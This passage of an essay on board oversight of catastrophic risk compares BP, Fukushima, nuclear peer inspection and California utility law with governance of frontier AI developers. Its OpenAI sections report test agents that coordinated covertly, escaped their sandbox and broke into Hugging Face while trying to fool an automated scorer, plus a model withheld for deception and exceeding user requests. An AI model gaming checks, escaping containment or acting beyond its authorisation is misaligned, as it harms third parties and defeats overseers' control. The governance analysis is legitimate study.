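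BP accepted the recommendations, but they covered only its five US refineries. In April 2010, while the independent monitor was still at work, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Managers had flown out that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. In 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had examined. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that fire with the Texas City explosion.

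An AI developer's board could make BP's mistake by tracking offensive answers and user complaints. These are frequent and easy to count, so the figures will probably improve, but the board will learn little from them about whether an agent could escape from a test. The nearest equivalent to an overdue inspection is a known weakness in a test network that engineers have not fixed by the date they promised.

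### The tsunami forecast at Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut power to its reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known of a forecast that such a wave might come.

In 2002 a government research body concluded that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike anywhere along a deep trench off Japan's east coast and cause a large tsunami. This included the stretch off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. The body later rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

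TEPCO's engineers calculated from the forecast that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, where the main buildings of four reactors stood on ground 10 meters high. They told Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, on June 10, 2008. The estimate astonished everyone who had not seen it before, according to the Tokyo High Court judgment. The engineers said a wall would have to be about 10 meters high to keep the water out by itself. Muto asked for more analysis. That summer, TEPCO decided to have a civil engineering society spend about three years studying the forecast, and to use an older method in the meantime. In February 2009, a manager mentioned at a meeting with the company's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible, but nobody asked him why they thought so.

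Forty-eight shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, all of them directors, to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). About 7.1 trillion yen was for compensating victims, 4.6 trillion for cleaning up contaminated land and 1.6 trillion for dealing with the wrecked plant. The court found that a fifth director had also neglected his duty, but he owed nothing because his failure began only in mid-2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

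The High Court canceled the whole award on June 6, 2025. Under Japanese law the shareholders had to prove carelessness rather than bad faith, but they also had to show that the executives could have foreseen the danger. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) names foreseeability as the central issue.

The judges required the executives to have foreseen only a tsunami above 10 meters, not the actual wave. But they reasoned that if the forecast was reliable enough to require action, the only adequate order would have been to shut the plant down, because the wave could have come while workers were still building defenses. By the same forecast, TEPCO would also have had to close a second plant nearby. The two plants supplied about 23% of the electricity its customers used, and TEPCO would have had to replace fuel that cost about half a yen per kilowatt-hour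 with fuel that cost 7 to 11 yen. The court therefore asked whether the forecast was reliable enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the power supply, and concluded that it was not, given its C grades and thin evidence.

Unfortunately, under this reasoning, the more drastic the remedy a judge has in mind, the stronger the evidence must be before directors have to do anything at all. The shareholders had argued for smaller steps, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground, according to Taipei Times (2025). The judges answered that engineers at the time would have started with a sea wall, not with waterproofing alone, and that running the plant during the work would still have been unacceptable. But Japan Atomic Power, another nuclear operator, had added an embankment and flood doors at its plant by September 2009. The court considered the doors inadequate,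 but partial protection is usually better than none.

By a rough calculation, TEPCO could not have justified shutting down the two plants on the basis of its own finances, but it might well have justified moving some generators uphill. A study TEPCO had commissioned put the annual chance of a 10-meter tsunami at one of the reactors slightly below 1 in 10,000. TEPCO received that study at the end of March 2011, after the accident, and an earlier one had put the chance about ten times lower. At 1 in 10,000, a loss of 13.32 trillion yen has an expected cost of about 1.3 billion yen a year. Replacing the two plants' electricity would have cost hundreds of billions of yen a year.

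The same problem could arise at an AI developer. Suppose its safety team predicts a 5% chance that a model will escape during training. If a court thinks the only adequate response is to abandon the model, it may decide that a disputed 5% estimate did not oblige the directors to act. The shareholders would have a stronger case if they named a modest precaution that the board could have ordered that week, such as disconnecting the training system from the internet.

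The executives also avoided criminal punishment. On March 5, 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), law professor Masahide Maeda considers the result predictable from earlier Japanese negligence cases. In the shareholders' case, one plaintiff promised to appeal to the Supreme Court, Arab News Japan (2025) reported. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

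Hamabe asks in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. The size of the 13 trillion yen TEPCO award probably added little to deterrence, because a director who would lose everything in a 1 billion yen judgment could lose no more in a larger one. Directors are more likely to think about their chance of having to pay, which the 2025 ruling reduced. Executives can lose their jobs with much less legal argument. In September 2026 the two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned over falsified earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

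### How American nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though nobody died. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake but corrected it in time, and nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

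By the end of 1979, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare them with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the law requires. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

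The rating is confidential. INPO gives it to the company's chief executive and has also announced ratings at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses the head of a badly run plant in front of his peers. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the effect of this embarrassment in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Federal regulators can read the inspection reports, but the public cannot. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents local residents from learning that their plant received a poor rating.

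If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board. In 1987 regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO judged the owner's recovery plans inadequate and took its criticism to the owner's directors in early 1988. The company's two top executives left within months. Unlike the directors of BP and TEPCO, these directors had received a blunt judgment of their managers from outsiders who ran similar plants.

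Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor ratings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, insures them against damage to their plants and long shutdowns. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under a separate federal law, every operator must help compensate the victims of an accident at any American plant, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how well the worst operator performs.

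Safety did improve, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor a year around 1980 to fewer than one now. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement was not all due to INPO. INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about a centimeter thick to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had caught the corrosion in time.

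After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore oil. It warned that oil companies compete more fiercely than electric utilities and guard their technology more closely. It also said the new body should be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for the industry. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API.

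### California's bargain with its utilities

California courts make utilities pay for property burned in fires that their power lines start, even if the utilities were not careless. In November 2018 a worn hook on a line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. The state needed its utilities to stay solvent, and in July 2019 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054 (AB 1054).

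The law created a fund of about $21 billion, half from customers and half from the utilities' shareholders, to pay claims from large fires. A utility that acted unreasonably has to repay what the fund spends on its behalf. If the utility holds a yearly safety certificate, state regulators presume it acted reasonably unless someone raises a "serious doubt". Without the certificate, it has to prove this itself. The certificate also caps what the company must repay, at roughly $4 billion for Southern California Edison, unless the company showed "conscious or willful disregard" for other people's safety, a test that resembles Delaware's test for bad faith.

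Section 8389 of the state's Public Utilities Code lists the conditions for the certificate. A utility must have an approved wildfire plan and be carrying it out. Its executives' pay must depend partly on safety. Its board must report to the state on safety and have a safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience". The statute does not define relevant experience or specify what the committee must do.

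Nobody appears to have measured whether these committees prevent fires. PG&E already had a board safety committee when its line started the Camp Fire, so having one was not enough. The company later introduced settings that cut the power almost instantly when something touches a line. It reported that they reduced fire ignitions on the lines using them by 68% in 2022 compared with earlier years. Engineers deserve most of the credit, although directors may have helped by approving the money.

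The certificate has also proved easy to obtain. In 2022 California's state auditor found that the state had approved utilities' wildfire plans despite serious deficiencies. Edison received a certificate less than a month before the Eaton Fire of January 2025, which killed at least 18 people near Los Angeles. Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire. If it did, the company will be presumed at first to have acted reasonably. In September 2025 the legislature added $18 billion to keep the fund from running out.

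### Which features would work for frontier AI

Refinery and reactor operators have advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers know the main ways a refinery can explode, and they can count the leaks and late inspections that make an explosion more likely. A reactor may run for 60 years with few changes to its basic design, so an inspection every two years remains useful, whereas an AI developer could replace its main model several times between inspections. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience and can close a plant, while most frontier AI laws are a year or two old, and they seldom let anyone stop a release.

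Aviation and nuclear power also started without these advantages. Engineers did not fully appreciate how cabin pressure could crack an airliner until two Comet jets broke up in 1954. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was already a clear warning in 1977, but the nuclear industry had not yet built a reliable way to collect such warnings. AI developers could start recording now each time an agent reaches a system it should not, each test that runs without monitoring, and each late repair. Some lessons also transfer easily between industries. Within three months of the Baker report, the Department of Energy (2007) recommended the report's findings to the US government's energy and nuclear facilities, which have little in common with a refinery.

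Aviation became safer largely by learning from crashes. Each accident was terrible for the people involved, but the industry could still investigate it and improve the next aircraft. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone learned anything from it. The nuclear industry was lucky that Three Mile Island, the American accident it learned most from, killed nobody. The Hugging Face incident may be similarly lucky for AI if other developers find out exactly what went wrong and check their own tests for the same problem.

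The lesson from BP is the easiest to apply because it does not depend on knowing how likely a disaster is. A board can compare what managers promised with what they did, even if the technology changes every few months. An independent monitor who reports to the directors would also suit an AI developer, though annual reports would be too infrequent.

Peer inspection would be harder to arrange among AI developers. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. AI developers do compete, and OpenAI would be reluctant to let Anthropic's engineers into its laboratories. Inspectors could avoid the most sensitive secrets by examining how a company contains its agents and protects its models from theft, rather than how it trains them. Companies have less to gain from keeping these safeguards secret, and each would suffer if a rival's accident led to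 a public backlash or a ban. Insurers cannot yet set accurate premiums for catastrophic AI risk because they have no record of losses, but they could refuse to cover a developer that would not let inspectors in.

California's bargain would be the hardest to copy. Utilities accepted its conditions because the courts were already making them pay for fires, and the Camp Fire had just bankrupted the largest of them. AI developers face no comparable threat, so they would have little reason to appoint expert directors in return for a cap on their liability. Lawmakers would first have to make them clearly liable for catastrophic harm. Lawmakers should also make the certificate expire when the company releases a much more capable model, because frontier AI can change a lot in a year.

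## How AI company boards have fared in a crisis

To stop a dangerous project, a board has to learn of the danger, have the authority to act, and survive the reaction of staff and investors. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, and most of them lost their seats within five days. In July 2026, the company's AI agents attacked another business, and it is unclear whether the directors knew enough beforehand to act.

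Anthropic and Meta have reported incidents similar to the second one, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but the public record does not show what their directors did.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

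On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. In a public statement, they accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

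On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told staff that the board had fired him over a breakdown in communication, not wrongdoing or safety practices. On Sunday Altman went to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

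By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, or resented a decision that nobody would explain.

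Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors won two concessions: Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats immediately, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

The staff and Microsoft had no votes on Altman's dismissal, but together they could have rebuilt much of OpenAI elsewhere. Microsoft had the computers, the money and extensive rights to use OpenAI's existing technology, which made the staff's threat to leave believable. If the staff had left, the directors might have kept control of the charity but had hardly anyone to carry out its mission.

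### What the directors had not been told

Toner gave her reasons six months later on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

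Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents involving safety. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

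These examples matter more than the ChatGPT launch because outside directors cannot test a model themselves. Toner caught the first error because she asked for a document, and the directors learned of the second only by luck.

Altman said he disagreed "respectfully but significantly" with Toner's recollection. Taylor and Summers defended him in *The Economist*, writing that they had found him forthcoming and that ChatGPT had begun as a research project that used a model already available for months. Altman has accepted some of the blame. He said in March 2024 that he should have handled his dispute with a director more gracefully, and he later called the affair a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

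The law firm WilmerHale finished its outside investigation that month, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving him a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI released the summary.

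The finding about safety contradicts Toner less than it seems to. She claimed that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, which is a breakdown in trust, not a judgment that a product was unsafe. The summary is also limited evidence, because OpenAI never published the full findings and the two directors who supervised the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

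### What witnesses said under oath

More evidence came from a suit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose.

In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the accusations with the people they concerned. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He did not show Altman the memo because he feared Altman would find a way to bury the problems.

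Sutskever also said that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. That weekend the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

Murati's testimony supported part of the directors' case. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety panel. But she had backed his return, and her name was at the top of the staff letter. Her support for him does not contradict her testimony, since she could have thought that losing him would wreck the company even if she believed he had misled her.

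In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The case therefore produced much evidence about November 2023 but did not decide whether the directors had been right.

Secrecy helped the directors dismiss Altman but hurt them afterwards. Toner said that if he had suspected anything, he would have done everything he could to stop them, and the events of that weekend suggest she was right. But because they had told almost nobody, they had no successor whom the staff would accept, no understanding with Microsoft and no statement of their reasons that they were willing to publish. They could have prepared at least the statement without alerting him. Three documented examples of false answers about safety reviews might not have kept 700 people from signing the letter, but the directors published no evidence when they accused Altman of being untrustworthy,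 and they asked the staff to accept the decision on trust.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The 2026 crisis began during routine tests in which OpenAI used a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards its customers' versions have, in test environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage.

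The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software. They then reached the internet and used exposed login details and previously unknown security flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers.

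METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible problems. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

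METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had more than a thousand transcripts, so their account of the agents is well supported. It does not help judge the people in charge, because the agreed scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

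### The warnings and who received them

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
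| July 5 | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the software server | Staff took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew about; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

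Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described this as several missed warning signs, and OpenAI largely agrees. It says that software for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Instead, a week after the agents finished, the company learned what they had done, and only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI itself.

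OpenAI said on July 24 that its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). This is the clearest public evidence that directors were involved. The company's main public account, published on August 26, does not mention the board or the committee. The technical report says the teams handling the incident reported regularly to "executive leadership". The public record does not show when any director first heard of the problem, whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June, or whether the committee had a say in restarting the tests.

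Even a well-informed board would not have made the decision on June 27, because on-call engineers have to make such decisions in minutes and directors meet only every few weeks. But a board can insist on a rule beforehand, for instance that any test stops if an agent reaches the internet without permission, and that only a named executive may restart it. OpenAI is now writing such rules. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It would be useful to know whether the committee had asked for such a rule before July.

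Directors can also miss important information because of how managers label it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody intended. A director who asks only about computer security might hear that engineers have fixed the server, but not the more worrying news that hundreds of agents cooperated to cheat.

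### One model released and one withheld

OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after the incident, according to Fortune (2026). It was also worried about its next major model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed development while it added safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was at that level and released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, saying in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections.

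On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive and came the day before its annual developer event. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that no private company should be making such decisions, since a more reckless rival could decide differently. He also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release, and found that in simulations it carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI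 models. The difference between the released and canceled models may be large, but outsiders cannot measure it.

The committee has the final say on releases, yet the public record does not show whether it ordered, approved or simply heard about either the cancellation or the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter, the committee's chair, had made no public comment on the recent incidents by the second week of September, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety work. A committee may have good reasons to give its advice in private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it asks hard questions or approves whatever it receives.

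Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, between the first and second of these decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment is good evidence that the Foundation was willing to add a critic with deep technical knowledge. It doesn't establish much about the cancellation, because nobody has said what part, if any, he played in it.

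Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the cancellation counts in the company's favor, but it is little evidence about the committee he joined.

### Disputes over the safety staff

Two disputes in 2026 concerned the employees on whom the committee relies for candid information.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) writes that both sides agree that separate senior researchers now lead the work on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself, and that all of them report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether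 these researchers still form a team.

For the board, the team's name matters less than who can describe the risks as a whole. If three specialists each report that their own area is acceptable, someone still has to notice that a model is good at both hacking and deceiving its testers. Under the new arrangement, that person seems to be Jain. She is a manager who helps make release decisions, so the committee would do well to hear from the specialists directly too.

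In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the incident.

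The three published a letter on October 8 denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to the press or behaved improperly with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it.

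Outsiders cannot determine whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company with dangerous technology has to punish real leaks. Either way, the former employees say that current staff are now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are less likely to warn a director. The committee could have reviewed the dismissals independently and announced the review, but the public record does not show whether it reviewed them.

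### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the OpenAI Foundation but no individual director. No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company's agents attacked or entered other systems, including foreign government databases of health information. According to the complaint,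 OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI had given its side of some of this in August. It said that it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown security flaws, a claim that makes the attack sound harder to foresee. It also described its own alert on July 19 as the start of the discovery, whereas the complaint says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The company conceded a good deal on the central point. Its public account says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, although the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

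The complaint also quotes Christiano's warning about loss of control without naming him, attributing it to "current and former employees". A director's frank public statement became evidence against the company within ten weeks. Other directors may decide to say less, which would be a pity, because his statement is one of the few things the public knows about how any committee member sees the risk.

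### What formal power was worth

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, the dismissal led to an investigation and some new directors, but Altman got his job back and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. More preparation might have helped them, but it could not have given them enough researchers to replace the company's own if they left.

The committee should find it easier to survive using its power to halt a release, because a delay costs money but everyone keeps their job and the staff have no popular leader to rally around. The power is also narrower. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released, so a veto over releases alone would not have stopped the attack. The committee's contractual right to approve other safety measures may cover internal tests, but the committee can use that right only if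 somebody tells it about the tests.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not test the power either, as far as anyone outside can tell, because OpenAI's managers defended the decision as their own. The committee's two formal requests for a delay might have tested it, but there is no public information on whether Altman objected to either. If he did and the committee prevailed, OpenAI's directors have more practical power than they had in 2023, but if he readily agreed, it is still unknown what would happen if he objected.

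## What directors without technical training can verify

A committee that can halt a release must still decide whether to believe the people who say the model is ready. Most directors cannot read the code or judge the tests themselves. Company law allows for this by letting them accept much of what they are told without verifying it.

### Reliance on managers and experts

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on managers, experts, the company's records, and reports from board committees. Directors may rely on an outside expert only if they reasonably believe that the matter is within her professional competence and the company chose her with reasonable care. The section exists because, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023) points out, nobody can expect directors to verify every detail they receive.

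Good faith is the most important and trickiest of these conditions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). In the 1985 TransUnion case, the directors said they had relied on the chief executive's 20-minute talk about the proposed buyout. The Delaware Supreme Court said the section covers "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that he had barely known the buyout's terms. In a 2000 case about a huge severance payment at Disney, the same court listed ways for a shareholder to defeat the defense, such as showing that the directors never actually relied on the expert, chose the expert carelessly, or missed something so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

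Under the statute, directors are to be "fully protected", but Skadden (2014) warns that this may be too optimistic. After the Court of Chancery's *Rural Metro* decision, a conscientious director could not be sure that the statute protected her reputation as well as her money.

Suppose a developer's head of safety tells the board that a new model passed every test for help with biological weapons. Section 141(e) lets a director rely on that statement. Her reliance is less clearly protected if he says that the model is safe, because it is doubtful whether anyone has the professional competence to predict what a new model will do with millions of users. She would probably still be protected, since the company employs him and she has no reason to distrust him, but that protection only affects who pays if he is wrong.

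### Centro's accounts and Star's casinos

Australian law expects directors to understand at least their company's accounts for themselves. In 2007, Centro, which owned shopping centers, published accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also left out about US$1.75 billion in guarantees that Centro had given after the financial year ended. ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, sued seven directors and the chief financial officer. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Judge John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that all seven directors had breached their duty of care by approving the accounts.

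The directors had a sympathetic case. Nobody doubted their honesty, and Middleton called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious. Managers had assured them that the accounts followed the rules, and the auditor, PwC, had cleared them. An expert witness said that outside directors rarely catch an error of this kind. The group's annual accounts ran to more than 3,000 pages.

Middleton did not expect the directors to check the arithmetic or know every accounting standard. But a note in the accounts explained in plain English that a debt was short-term unless Centro had the right to put off repaying it for at least 12 months. The directors also received regular papers about the group's borrowing, so they could have seen the problem by comparing the accounts they were about to approve with what they already knew. He had little sympathy for complaints about the volume of paper, because "a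 board can control the information it receives".

The penalties in the Centro case were light. The chief executive paid A$30,000, the chief financial officer received a two-year ban, and the six outside directors faced only formal declarations and legal costs, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*.

*Centro* would not automatically apply to a safety report. Australian law requires directors to approve the accounts, and Middleton accepted that the volume of documents might excuse inattention to less significant ones. *For Directors, A Wake-Up Call from Down Under* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) also reassured American readers that Delaware directors could still rely on managers and experts. Middleton's method of comparing two documents is still useful, because it takes patience but no technical training.

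ASIC later sued the board of Star Entertainment, a casino company. *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes it as the first such case about oversight of a non-financial risk. Star did business with Suncity, which brought in wealthy gamblers, despite reports of Suncity's criminal links. Suncity's turnover at Star reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. Star's customers also obtained more than A$900 million with Chinese bank cards, which the card company did not allow to be used for gambling.

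In March 2026 Judge Michael Lee found that Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and its chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties by failing to tell the board about problems with the cards. Bekier had also failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's anti-money-laundering controls. Lee dismissed ASIC's claims against all seven outside directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal, according to its *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. In June Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years.

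Lee stressed that he was not endorsing the board. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* (2026) reports that the claims failed because of how ASIC framed its case, and that Lee thought the directors had been too passive about information on serious risks. The law firm JWS (2026) notes that he confirmed directors' right to rely on managers unless the directors know of facts that make such reliance unsafe, or would know of them if they took ordinary care. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that he also repeated Middleton's remark about controlling information and criticized board packs of 300 to 700 pages.

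Some directors now use AI to summarize board packs. The law firm Ashurst concludes from *Star* that these summaries cannot replace genuine engagement with the papers, and that a board needs a formal policy on using them. AI developers face a further problem because the model that writes the summary may be the one the papers are about.

The Centro and Star rulings give directors good reason to read the papers they are given, but much less reason to ask for information missing from them. Centro's directors lost because the facts were already in their papers, while Star's directors won partly because executives had kept some of the facts from them.

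### Which claims a layperson can check

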